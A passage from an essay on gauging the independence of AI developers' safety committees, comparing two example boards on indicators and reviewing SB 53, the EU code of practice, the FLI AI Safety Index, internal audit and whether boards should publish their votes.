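| Fate of objectors | More than 10 points worse than colleagues | 1 of 8 (13%), against 10% of colleagues | 3 of 6 (50%), against 10% of colleagues: warning |
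| Exempt deployments | Above 10% | 2 of 22 (9%) | 15 of 35 (43%): warning |
| Loosened rules | Any | None | 1: warning |
| **Total** | | **4 warnings** | **9 warnings** |

The warning thresholds are rough judgements. An ordinary company's board would probably trigger the warnings for changes, options and requests, but a major AI release deserves more scrutiny than a routine business decision such as signing a lease.

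Seven indicators count against Birch alone. Its committee decides quickly, mostly on management's evidence, and rarely changes anything. The 15 deployments it never saw are probably the most serious problem, because the committee can't make them safer. The two committees don't differ on options or members' appointments.

Counting dissents makes the weaker of these two boards look more independent. At Alder, management changed seven releases to meet members' objections, so nobody dissented. At Birch, two releases went ahead over a member's objection, and half of the people who had objected to a release were gone within a year.

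Some of these differences could be due to chance. If the two committees were equally likely to get a release changed, a gap as wide as seven to one would occur only about 4 percent of the time. The difference in what happened to objectors is much weaker evidence because it is based on only 14 people.

The total can mislead too, because it gives an empty seat the same weight as 15 unreviewed deployments. A company could offset a serious failing by fixing a few minor ones, so it is better to read the indicators individually.

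Outsiders could easily pick the wrong committee. They might be able to check appointments, empty seats, published dissents and loosened rules. On those four indicators, Alder has three warnings and Birch has two.

### What the law and the EU code require

Current rules mostly require companies to have oversight and describe it. None of the governance provisions listed by the Future of Life Institute requires a company to publish how often its safety board changed or stopped a release.

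California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to describe the internal governance practices that ensure they follow their own safety processes. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain the same requirement. A company could meet this requirement by describing a committee without revealing any of its decisions.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Companies must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally and monthly updates on the investigation. This should create records of who objected and what the company did next, but the public won't see them. Illinois has similar protections and requires an annual independent compliance audit.

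The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, though signing it is voluntary. Signatories must assign oversight of how they manage the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. They must also make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management processes are adequate. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include challenging decisions about risk and not retaliating against people who raise concerns.

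The code's rules on records are probably the most useful for testing a safety board. Companies must document their key decisions about risk and the reasons for them, keep the documents for at least ten years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. If the documents include both the plan management submitted and the one the committee approved, the AI Office could calculate several of the indicators. The public would still depend on the office to report what it found.

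### What the AI Safety Index scores

None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index counts how often an oversight body changed, delayed or refused a release. The index's section on governance and accountability has four indicators, one on legal structure and three on how the company treats whistleblowers.

In July 2026 Anthropic had the highest grade for governance, a B, followed by OpenAI with a C, Google DeepMind with a C− and Meta with a D+. The other five companies got a D− or an F. The top four companies' whistleblowing policies all scored between 4.7 and 5.7 out of 10, so the differences in their grades probably reflect their structures and records more than these policies. None of the nine companies scored any points for monitoring objectors for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation, or for measuring how well its whistleblowing system worked.

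A separate part of the index covers who makes, checks and oversees decisions under each company's safety framework. Meta's April 2026 framework has its Chief AI Officer approve releases and doesn't specify what power the board has over releases. Google DeepMind's framework names no board-level risk committee, and xAI's doesn't define who makes the decision. Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its main procedures, but not of whether the outcomes are safe.

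These grades help compare what companies promise, but they show much less about how oversight works in practice. They rest largely on public documents and company disclosures, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven expert reviewers also each chose how to weight the indicators. The index can miss recent changes too. Its entry on Anthropic's structure repeats the summer 2025 text, so it doesn't mention the board seat that became vacant in May 2026.

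### Ethics boards and internal audit

Schuett and colleagues suggest several ways to protect an AI ethics board from the company it oversees. A special committee could choose the first members, who would then choose their successors. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct. Members should never be removed for how they decided a case. The board should also be able to call an urgent meeting without the company's permission.

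Money should reach the board indirectly, so that the company can't threaten to withhold it after an unwelcome decision. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, has a budget of $20 million a year, which Meta pays through a trust several years in advance.

Schuett and colleagues also warn that if a decision needs too large a majority, or too many members present, the board may be unable to act. That would be most dangerous where the board has only a right to object.

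None of this helps if the company doesn't consult the board. In 2022 Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first asking its AI ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board. A count of projects exempt from board review would have included the drones, which a count of the board's decisions would have left out.

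Internal audit is a more established way of checking whether oversight works. An internal audit team belongs to the company but reports to the board of directors rather than management. Schuett explains that a chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that report. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company was only superficially following its safety framework. Whistleblowers could also approach them outside the normal chain of command. When Schuett wrote, the leading AI developers did not seem to have such a team.

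Audits can cover the models, the systems around them or the company's governance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes safety committees, release decisions and powers to override them under governance. It rates governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive to releases, partly because they need little specialist equipment and governance structures change slowly.

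An internal audit team could calculate all eleven indicators, and the company could publish the results without revealing sensitive details. Embedded assessors like those at OpenAI could help, but their first tasks concern models more than committees. The main difficulty is that there are few decisions to audit. Gomez and colleagues put the time between major releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would cover only about three releases. The auditors would have to combine several years or include smaller releases.

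Management can capture internal audit, just as it can capture a safety board. Schuett acknowledges this, and adds that audits slow work down and depend on the auditors' ability to recognize bad practice. Hiring an outside firm would make the audit more independent but expose more secrets. Gomez and colleagues favor having an employee lead the audit and outside specialists do part of the work.

### Should safety boards publish their votes?

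Publishing votes would give members a reason to object even when they expect to lose, because outsiders would see who objected. In China, where dissents are public, well-known directors were more likely to dissent. Outsiders would also know to look more closely at a release if the vote was split.

One objection to publishing votes is that members would perform for an audience. A safety researcher might vote against an acceptable release to keep the respect of other researchers, while a member with ties to investors might vote for a doubtful one to reassure them. The Chinese evidence can't rule this out, because directors with a reputation to protect may be more diligent or just more eager to appear so. But even with publication, Chinese independent directors dissented only about once in 800 votes.

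A stronger objection is that publication could lead members to settle disagreements privately, outside meetings, as Khanna and Ma suggest happens in China. That isn't necessarily bad, because management may answer a member's doubts by adding a safeguard, which makes the release safer even though the public loses a recorded dissent. But if the chair just talks the member into silence, the public loses the dissent and the release is no safer. The share of releases that management changes after review could help distinguish these cases. If publication led to fewer dissents but more changes, members would probably be negotiating. If both fell, they would more likely be giving in to pressure.

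Publishing a member's reasons can also create a security problem, since they might describe an unfixed flaw or a way to misuse the model. Boards have handled publication differently. Meta's Oversight Board sends minutes to its members within a week and does not publish them, though it has sometimes let reporters attend meetings. Google planned for its AI ethics council to publish summaries of its discussions, but closed the council a week after announcing it. Axon's board published two annual reports.

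A reasonable compromise would be to publish the vote count soon after a release, and the names and reasons a year later, with dangerous details removed. Auditors would get the full minutes immediately. The delay would make members less tempted to perform for the public, but most would still care about their reputations a year later.

On a small committee, even vote totals could reveal who dissented. If OpenAI published a split vote by the SSC, many people would guess that Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano had voted no. Publishing combined totals for several releases would make dissenters harder to identify, but outsiders would no longer know which release the members had disagreed about.
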